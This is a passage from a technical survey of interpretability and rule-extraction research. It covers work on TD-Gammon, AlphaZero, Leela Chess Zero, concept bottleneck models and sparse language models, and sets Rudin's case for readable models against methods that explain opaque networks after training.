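Another lesson came from the final match of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled 4-4, which allowed him four moves of four points. He used two to hit an opposing checker and two to bring a pair of checkers from the 11 point to the 7 point. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon made the same hit but moved a pair from the 21 point to the 17 point, a play experts would have rejected. In TD-Gammon's rollout, this play scored nearly a tenth of a point per game better, and experts concluded that they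 had undervalued the 17 point as a defensive position.

Differences this small are hard to detect in ordinary play. If game results have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, a player would need about 1,350 games with each play for a difference of 0.1 points to equal two standard errors. A rollout can include that many games, but the program playing them may misjudge the same kind of position every time. Tesauro notes that programs trained by self-play in checkers and Go have developed bad strategies that seemed to work only because each program was playing a copy of itself. He considered this less likely in backgammon, where the dice force a program to explore more positions. The tournament successes are more independent evidence, but Tesauro gives no figures for them.

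Players learned all this by analysing positions, not by running a rule-extraction algorithm on the network, and neither of Tesauro's papers describes such an algorithm. The players still arrived at a rule, which is to use the 1 to split when the opening roll is 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. Anyone can apply it without a computer, but it covers only 3 of the 15 possible opening rolls and doesn't explain why splitting is better.

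### What two hidden units detected

*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) shows the weights into two hidden units of an earlier network, both of which raise the estimate of Black's chances. The network received only the positions of the checkers and whose turn it was, and had 198 inputs and 40 hidden units. It won 66.2 percent of its games against a commercial program, compared with 59.4 percent for the best network trained on an expert's choices.

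One unit measures the race. Black's checkers have negative weights that grow steadily with their distance from home, so their weighted sum roughly measures how far Black still has to go. Checkers that Black has taken off the board count in Black's favour, and those that White has taken off count against Black.

The other unit measures Black's chances of a successful attack. It has strong positive weights for points that Black holds in its home board and for hit White checkers that have not yet re-entered play. Exposed White checkers also add to the sum, while points that White holds in Black's home board reduce it.

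An experienced player can name both units, but a rule would also have to state how large each unit's sum must be and how it combines with the outputs of the other 38 units. Tesauro wrote that a player could interpret only some of the structure in the weights, and he did not remove either unit to see how play changed.

The two displayed units also come from an earlier network than the versions of TD-Gammon that played the masters. That network already tended to split its back checkers early instead of slotting, so this preference did not depend on the hand-designed features, but neither unit explains it.

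### Why estimates of winning chances resist rules

A value network gives a number for each position, such as the probability of winning. The program scores the position after every legal move and picks the move with the best score, so small differences between similar positions decide how it plays. Tesauro illustrated this with a choice between two moves:

| | Move A | Move B | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
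| True chance of winning | 84.6% | 84.0% | – |
| Estimate by network 1 | 84.2% | 84.3% | B |
| Estimate by network 2 | 71.9% | 62.1% | A |

Network 1 picks the wrong move even though its estimates for both moves are almost exactly right, while Network 2 picks the right one with estimates that are far off. Tesauro's networks were more like Network 2. Their estimates were typically off by about 10 percent, while the best move was often better than the alternatives by 1 percent or less. They still played well because they made nearly the same error for every move in a position, so the errors cancelled when the moves were compared.

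An extracted decision tree could easily lose this advantage. A tree that gives one number per leaf can't distinguish between two moves that lead to the same leaf. If they lead to different leaves, the tree may greatly exaggerate the difference between them or rank the wrong move higher. A tree could therefore match the network's estimates closely on average and still play badly, so its fidelity should be measured by the moves it chooses. When Tesauro trained a network on a simple endgame, its estimates kept improving after its choice of moves had started to get worse.

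Predicting the move directly would avoid the comparison, and VIPER's tree did this for Pong. But Pong has only three actions, whereas the legal moves in backgammon change with every position and roll.

The value of a feature also depends on the rest of the board. Holding the 7 point is valuable early on, when it blocks the opponent and gives a player's other checkers a place to land, but it becomes a liability once those checkers are home. Many rules, such as "hold the 7 point", therefore need exceptions.

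Look-ahead adds another difficulty. TD-Gammon 2.0 searched two plies deep (one turn for each player). AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, uses its network to guide a much larger search, both in choosing which moves to explore and in estimating the outcome of each position it reaches. It generally plays the move it has explored most, so even a perfect description of the network could predict a different move.

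### Human concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) investigates whether a network that had never seen a human game represents chess in terms that people use. It uses probes, which researchers have also applied to speech recognisers.

1. **Define the concepts.** Write each concept as a function that a computer can evaluate for any position, such as "the player has both bishops". McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 of these and took others from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program.
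2. **Record activations.** Run up to 100,000 positions from human games through the network and store its activations z after each of its 20 blocks of layers.
3. **Fit a probe.** For a numerical concept c, choose the weights w and constant b that minimise (w·z + b − c)² plus a penalty on large weights. The network itself stays unchanged.
4. **Test it.** Measure the probe's accuracy on new positions, and repeat for every block and for many stages of training.

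The probes predicted many concepts well, though not perfectly. For a typical concept, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps, after which it rose quickly over roughly the network's first ten blocks. Predictions from the raw input and from an untrained network were much poorer, so training had made the concepts easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that the network uses the concepts.

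They came closer to rule extraction when they approximated the network's estimate of the result, v, by a formula based on the number of pieces:

v ≈ tanh(w₁ × (difference in pawns) + … + w₅ × (difference in queens) + b)

where tanh keeps the result between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. As training went on, the ratios between the weights approached the values in chess books, where a queen is worth 9 pawns, a rook 5, and a bishop or knight 3.

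This formula is readable but leaves out most of chess. Suppose a pawn has a weight of 0.1 and b is 0. A player who gives up a queen for a knight and a bishop loses 3 points, so the formula gives tanh(−0.3), or about −0.29. Schut and colleagues describe a line in which AlphaZero makes this exchange and stands better, because a black pawn on the square h6 leaves Black's king exposed. If that pawn had not moved there, White would be losing. The formula gives both positions the same value because it only counts pieces.

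Training AlphaZero several times produced networks that preferred different moves, which is another reason for caution. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, many experts consider Black's knight move to f6 and pawn move to a6 equally good. Two of four trained networks gave the knight move a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. Someone who extracted rules from only one of these networks could mistake an accident of training for a discovery about chess.

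### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts they had already defined. Another method found patterns in AlphaZero's later layers, but most of them remained unexplained. Schut and colleagues therefore searched the network for concepts without naming them first.

1. **Choose positions.** Take positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of different strength disagree about the best move, since these may depend on something AlphaZero learned late in training.
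2. **Compare lines of play.** Run the search, and record the network's activations at each step t of the line AlphaZero chose (z⁺ₜ) and of a worse line (z⁻ₜ).
3. **Find a direction.** Look for a vector v with as few large entries as possible, such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step. For a plan that *avoids* something, reverse the inequality. (A vector of zeros also satisfies the condition as printed, so the calculation has to exclude it.)
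4. **Test whether it can be taught.** Find other positions that satisfy the same condition, and train an earlier version of AlphaZero to copy the final version's moves on some of them. Keep the concept if this helps on the rest more than training on random positions does.
5. **Test whether it is new.** Keep the concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstruct v better than patterns from grandmasters' games.

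The fourth step removed 97.6 percent of the concepts, and the fifth removed 27.1 percent of those left, so fewer than 2 percent remained. Passing the fifth step is only indirect evidence of novelty, because people may know ideas that rarely appear in their games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for nearly every concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

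| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(The paper prints a gain of 6 percent for the fourth player.)

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, the variation in the changes implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, which is encouraging but much less certain.

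The larger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group for the grandmasters, whereas the AI students in the fourth step had a comparison with random positions. The grandmasters may have improved because they had learned to expect surprising moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, or because the later puzzles happened to be easier. A second group that studied random AlphaZero positions would help separate these explanations. The study also didn't test whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards.

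### How a direction differs from a rule

In this study, a concept is a direction v in the space of activations. The dot product v·z measures how strongly a position's activations z point in that direction. If v is (1, 0, −1) and z is (4, 2, 1), the score is 3.

This differs from a rule in three ways. First, a rule's condition is written in terms of the input, such as "a black pawn stands on h6", whereas computing the score requires running the network to obtain thousands of activations. Second, the score only rises or falls, with no cutoff to determine when a rule would apply. Third, a rule specifies what the network will do. The inequality requires only that the line AlphaZero chose score higher than a worse one, and many directions could satisfy it without influencing the choice.

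Schut and colleagues note that their method gives no written description of a concept. They roughly describe one concept as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. The grandmasters studied examples. If they did learn the concepts from these, people can learn from a network without anyone extracting a rule, but they can't check what they learned for exceptions as they could with a written rule.

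### Look-ahead inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) went beyond probes and changed the activations of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. They switched off its search and studied only the network that proposes moves, a 15-layer transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

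The test used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should already affect its choice of first move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They changed a position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They then ran the original position again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. Doing this in layer 10 for the square where the *third* move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower its probability from 50 to 13 percent. Patching the most influential of the squares with no obvious connection to the first or third move reduced the log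 odds by an average of only 0.55.

They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. It is one of about 1.5 million attention entries the network has for each position. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles, enough to take a probability of 50 percent down to 18 percent or less. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy.

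This is stronger evidence than a probe alone could give, but it comes from puzzles chosen because they probably require look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They had also fine-tuned the network to use only the current position, without the preceding ones, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), which studies the same version. This made altered positions easier to create and left the network's performance equivalent.

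The network may not act on the look-ahead found inside it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to get a move from each one. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which a middle layer gave the right move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles led to checkmate. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed look-ahead in these positions too.

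In 87.3 percent of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers increasingly favour safe play. When they shifted the activations away from this preference, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had missed. This is good evidence that the preference for safety caused many of the mistakes. It doesn't show that the shift improves play overall, because the shift might spoil positions where the quiet move is best.

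Someone who examined only the middle layers might have written the rule "if there is a forced checkmate in two moves, play it", but the network's actual moves would have broken it. The rule "prefer a quiet move to a sacrifice" describes the mistakes better but also has many exceptions. In a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, 26 percent of those the network solved involved a sacrifice.

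## Changing the training instead

A wrong rule can do more harm when it describes a program that advises judges on bail than when it describes a chess network, because someone could lose their freedom rather than a game. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that for high-stakes decisions like bail, people should train readable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones.

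### Rudin's case against extraction

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of the opaque model's behavior, which includes extracted trees and rule sets. If the explanation matched the original in every case, people could use the readable model instead. If it agrees in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and she concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the original model.

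Running both models on a case shows whether they agree, but not whether they agree for the same reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only because race correlates with age and criminal history. If so, a rule that mentions race could predict COMPAS's answers well but misdescribe how it reaches them.

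Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than switching algorithms did.

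Her best-known example comes from CORELS, a program that looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. On records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS predicted an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicted no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the true and false positive rates of these three rules are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

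That is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it.

Her argument is also mainly about high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which makes the same case, lists handwriting recognition among the low-stakes uses. The argument therefore applies to the heart-disease networks much more than to the digit or backgammon networks.

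### Which replies have evidence behind them

Many networks already exist, and a hospital that buys a readable model tomorrow still won't know what its old network got wrong last year. But this doesn't justify keeping the old network. Rudin suggests a rule forbidding opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well.

A model extracted from a network can replace it. On some of Craven's tasks, Trepan's trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. Using such a tree instead of the network would satisfy Rudin, even if the tree and the network sometimes disagreed.

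Another reply is that readable models don't match networks on speech, images or language. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, but thinks designers can build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy. In the measurements below, readability reduced accuracy in speech recognition and bird identification but not in grading x-rays, and in language models it has so far required far more computation.

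The best-supported reply is that partial rules can expose faults. The automaton extracted from the email-address network was useless, but extracting it revealed that the network accepted "25.net". The automaton's low fidelity did no harm because running the network on that string confirmed the fault. Rudin makes a similar concession about a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on x-ray images, which indicates the type of equipment and not the patient's condition. She writes that a readable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed this. However, rules that reveal no fault are poor evidence that the network has none.

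### Tree regularisation

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, keep the neural network but train it so that a small decision tree can imitate it. Training minimises

λΩ(W) + Σₙ loss(yₙ, ŷₙ)

where W stands for all the network's weights, yₙ is the correct answer for example n and ŷₙ is the network's answer. The penalty Ω(W) measures how complicated a tree the network needs:

1. **Record the answers.** Run the training examples through the network with its current weights.
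2. **Grow a tree.** Train an ordinary decision tree to reproduce those answers, and prune it.
3. **Measure the tree.** Count how many tests each example passes through, and take the average. If 60 percent of examples need two tests and 40 percent need five, Ω is 3.2.
4. **Estimate the slope.** Backpropagation needs to know how Ω changes with each weight, but growing a tree gives no such slope. A second, small network therefore learns to predict Ω from W, and training uses the slope of its prediction.

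The second network learns from weights that the main network had during training, plus some random weights. It minimises the squared difference between its predictions of Ω and the true values.

One experiment used recordings of 630 American English speakers. The task was to detect stops, sounds such as "b" and "g" made by blocking the flow of air. The table gives accuracy as AUC, the measure used for the pneumonia models.

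| Model | AUC | Average tests in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, 75 units | 0.962 | 69 |
| Ordinary network, 5 units | 0.945 | 49 |
| Regularised network, 75 units, λ = 10 | 0.929 | 47 |
| Regularised network, 75 units, λ = 500 | 0.900 | 28 |
| Regularised network, 75 units, λ = 800 | 0.747 | 23 |
| Decision tree learned from the data | 0.867 | 59 |

At λ = 500, the regularised network beat the directly learned tree while needing about half as many tests. But its AUC was 0.06 lower than the ordinary network's, and few people would want to follow 28 tests to get one answer. The five-unit network did better than the regularised network with λ = 10 and needed only about two more tests. Choosing a smaller network therefore gives part of the benefit, and regularisation is more useful for getting well below 40 tests.

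The AUC figures are for the networks, which the trees only approximate. In Wu and colleagues' fidelity tests, the tree agreed with the regularised network on 85 percent of the speech examples. On medical predictions for patients with HIV or sepsis, fidelity ranged from 81 to 93 percent. Trepan reached 89 to 97 percent on networks trained without this penalty, although on different and probably easier tasks. Rudin's objection applies even after this special training, because people would still be reading an imperfect imitation of an opaque network.

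The extra computation was modest. One pass through the speech data took 2,116 seconds, or 3,977 when it included training the second network. That training was necessary only every 25 passes, so the average was 2,191 seconds.

A sepsis specialist noticed that one of the trees predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with it. This led to useful hypotheses about factors missing from the records. But a tree extracted from an ordinary network could raise the same kind of question, and only a tree extracted from the network the hospital uses would describe that network.

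Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, later wrote that it is often unreasonable to expect one tree to predict well for all inputs. Their version penalises the complexity of several trees, one for each region of the input space defined beforehand. A user has more trees to read, but needs only one for any given case.

### Concept bottleneck models

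A decision tree that splits on individual pixels is hard to interpret, so image networks need another approach. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes a network that answers in two steps. The first part, g, turns an image x into a list of concepts that people have chosen, such as "bone spurs" in a knee x-ray. The second part, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so the whole model is f(g(x)).

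People must label every training image with its concepts c as well as the answer y. The two parts can then learn in any of three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts and g learns to predict them. In sequential training, g learns first and f learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimise

Σᵢ [ L(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

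The first term is the error in the answer, and the second is the error in each concept j. When λ is 0, this is ordinary training.

Koh and colleagues tested the models on grading arthritis from x-rays, with 10 concepts, and on recognising 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Training | Typical error in x-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.441 | 17.5% |
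| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not increase errors on x-rays. On birds, joint training produced about 14 percent more mistakes than ordinary training, and the other two methods produced nearly 40 percent more.

Koh and colleagues also compared special training with reading concepts from an ordinary network afterwards. Linear probes on the ordinary bird network got 9.3 percent of the concepts wrong, while the jointly trained model got 3.1 percent wrong. Users can also correct the bottleneck model's concepts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that concept to "no", and the model will update its answer. Such corrections raised accuracy well above that of the ordinary network.

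But how g finds the concepts remains unexplained. In the x-ray model, even f is a three-layer neural network, so a reader can see the ten concepts but not a rule that combines them. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, so g could learn to recognise the species and fill in its usual wing colour without looking at the wing. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu found that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. According to *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), the need for concept labels is another major limitation, since many tasks don't have them.

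*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the concepts help people. In one study, 363 participants each judged whether ten emails were fraudulent. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure", and was wrong about two of the ten emails.

| Help from the model | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
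| Answer only | 81% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% |
| Answer and concepts that participants could change | 83% |

Seeing the concepts was not significantly better than seeing the answer alone. On emails that the model got wrong, it did raise accuracy from 55 to 68 percent, but this result was barely statistically significant. Across this study and another on identifying sparrows, Bogani and colleagues found that concepts helped only if the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people actively tried changing them.

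### Reading a finished language model

A language model predicts the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Its individual units seldom have a single meaning, so researchers first look for better units. Sparse autoencoders, which the speech and driving studies also used, approximate the activations x at one point in a finished model as

x ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction for feature j, and fⱼ(x), which is never negative, is how active that feature is. Training reduces the difference between the two sides while penalising the use of many features at once. If x is close to 3d₁₂ + 2d₄₀, two features out of thousands account for nearly all of it.

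A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it imitates a calculation instead of rebuilding a set of activations. It predicts the output of one feed-forward block, a part of the model that processes each token separately, from the block's input. Its features therefore show which inputs lead to which outputs. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the faithfulness of such replacements by inserting them into the model and checking how much worse the model predicts the next token.

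Neither method produces rules. A person, or another language model, usually looks at texts that strongly activate a feature and guesses what they have in common. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) consider this subjective and often incomplete. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, they instead extract explicit rules from GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model with about 120 million parameters.

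Friedman and colleagues' rules describe attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head weights each earlier token and adds up their contributions. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output and used existing autoencoders for the inputs. They then calculated two scores from the head's parameters. The attention score shows how strongly a feature of the current token makes the head attend to a feature of an earlier one. The value score shows how much the earlier feature raises the output feature. The researchers wrote a rule when both scores were positive.

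For one output feature in the first layer, the main rule is "if the text contained 'If' earlier and the current token is 'then', the feature is active". Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule, because any number of tokens may lie between the two words. To find such rules, they select 100 earlier-token features, pair each with 100 current-token features, and rank the 10,000 pairs by their weights or by their effect on a small set of examples. Around 100 rules joined by "or" describe most features well, although features in later layers need more rules, and the rules fit them less closely.

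The rules for some features also need exceptions. One feature is active for "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but "twitter" in the text draws attention away and weakens it. Friedman and colleagues confirmed this kind of effect by inserting distracting words, and more copies weakened the features further. Their figures for how common such exceptions are range from over a quarter of features to a majority. People who look only at texts that activate a feature would easily miss the exceptions, because those are the cases where it stays inactive. Other features depend on counts, such as one that is more active when "games" appears several times.

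These are real if-then rules from an ordinarily trained language model, but they were tested leniently. The rules only had to separate the 100 texts where a feature was most active from 100 where it was completely inactive, and the test left out the doubtful cases in between. The test also measured agreement with an autoencoder feature, not with the token GPT-2 predicts, so it doesn't measure fidelity to the whole model.

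### Training a language model to be sparse

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 remained. This left each unit with only a few connections for a person to trace.

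They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same prediction loss. Freezing only the circuit's own units severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

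The circuit for closing a quoted string has nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes double from single. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit shows how the model carries out the rule "close with the same kind of mark that opened the string".

Another circuit, which closes nested lists, has a flaw. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all previous tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average only 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would misjudge the depth of long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so studying a specially trained model can also suggest what to test in an ordinary one.

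Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect them to match the most capable models. They explained only three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day.

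The methods for language models compare as follows:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Largest model | Check of faithfulness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, as in Friedman and colleagues | Activations of a finished model | Features | GPT-2 small | Error in rebuilding the activations | Training a second network |
| Transcoder, as in Yan and colleagues | Inputs and outputs of a feed-forward block | Features that link the two | 27 billion parameters | Rise in the model's prediction loss | Training a second network |
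| Attention rules | Autoencoder features and a head's weights | About 100 rules per feature | GPT-2 small | Whether the rules predict the feature | An autoencoder for every head |
| Weight-sparse training | Python code | A model with small circuits | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Removing the circuit, or everything else | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

### Linking a sparse model to an ordinary one

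Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and feed-forward layer. Training pushed the predictions to match the ordinary model's own when a calculation started in one model and finished in the other.

They then gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal to "single", and sent the change across a bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. This is a promising way to keep using the ordinary model, but the experiments covered only two hand-picked signals in four-layer models. They show that the ordinary model responds to the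 translated signal, but they don't establish that it uses the same circuit.

### Comparisons from 2026

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) applied the same test to sparse and ordinary models. They set a single weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it didn't.

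Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring the weight just where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.002, the rule recovers 80 percent of the effect. If restoring it just where the rule doesn't apply reduces the rise to 0.009, those places account for 10 percent. A rule passes if it applies to no more than half of the text, recovers at least 75 percent of the effect, and leaves at most 25 percent to be recovered by restoring the weight elsewhere.

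| Model | Weights with a passing rule, same text | Weights with a reliable rule, new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The share of weights with reliable rules was about six times as large in the sparse model, but still less than a tenth of its nonzero weights. Testing single weights favours sparse models, though, because an ordinary model may be easier to understand through features that combine many weights. The drop on new text is a reason to be cautious about any explanation checked only on the examples that inspired it.

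Yan and colleagues' own method gives ordinary models some of the same advantage after training. It approximates a weight matrix W by a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each unit between A and B connects to only a few inputs and outputs. The method chooses A and B so that AB produces outputs close to W's on sample text. If no text is available, it keeps AB close to W itself.

To make the test fair, Yan and colleagues generally compared circuits only when the replacements predicted text almost equally well. Their method used less than 1 percent as much data as transcoders and other trained replacements, and typically needed fewer connections to perform the same tasks. In a comparison that included a model trained to be sparse, they also replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small, after some further tuning. These results are encouraging for ordinary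 training, but having few connections doesn't guarantee that a person can understand a circuit.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would give both approaches the same task, data and amount of computation. Gao and colleagues matched their models by prediction loss, which leaves out the computation needed for sparse training. If a sparse model needs 100 times as much computation to train, a team with the same amount of computation could train an ordinary model and use the other 99 percent to extract rules from it. None of these studies used that much computation for extraction.

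It would also measure fidelity and human understanding separately. Craven tested networks with and without soft weight-sharing on the same tasks but did not report fidelity for the ordinary networks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim checked their rules against the models but did not test whether people could use the rules. Bogani and colleagues measured how well people did with a bottleneck model but did not give another group rules extracted from an ordinary network.

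One suitable test is to show people the rules from either approach and ask them to predict the model's answers on new cases, including cases where the model is wrong. Rudin's milder policy proposal would supply some of the accuracy figures by requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how well readable models do on the same task.
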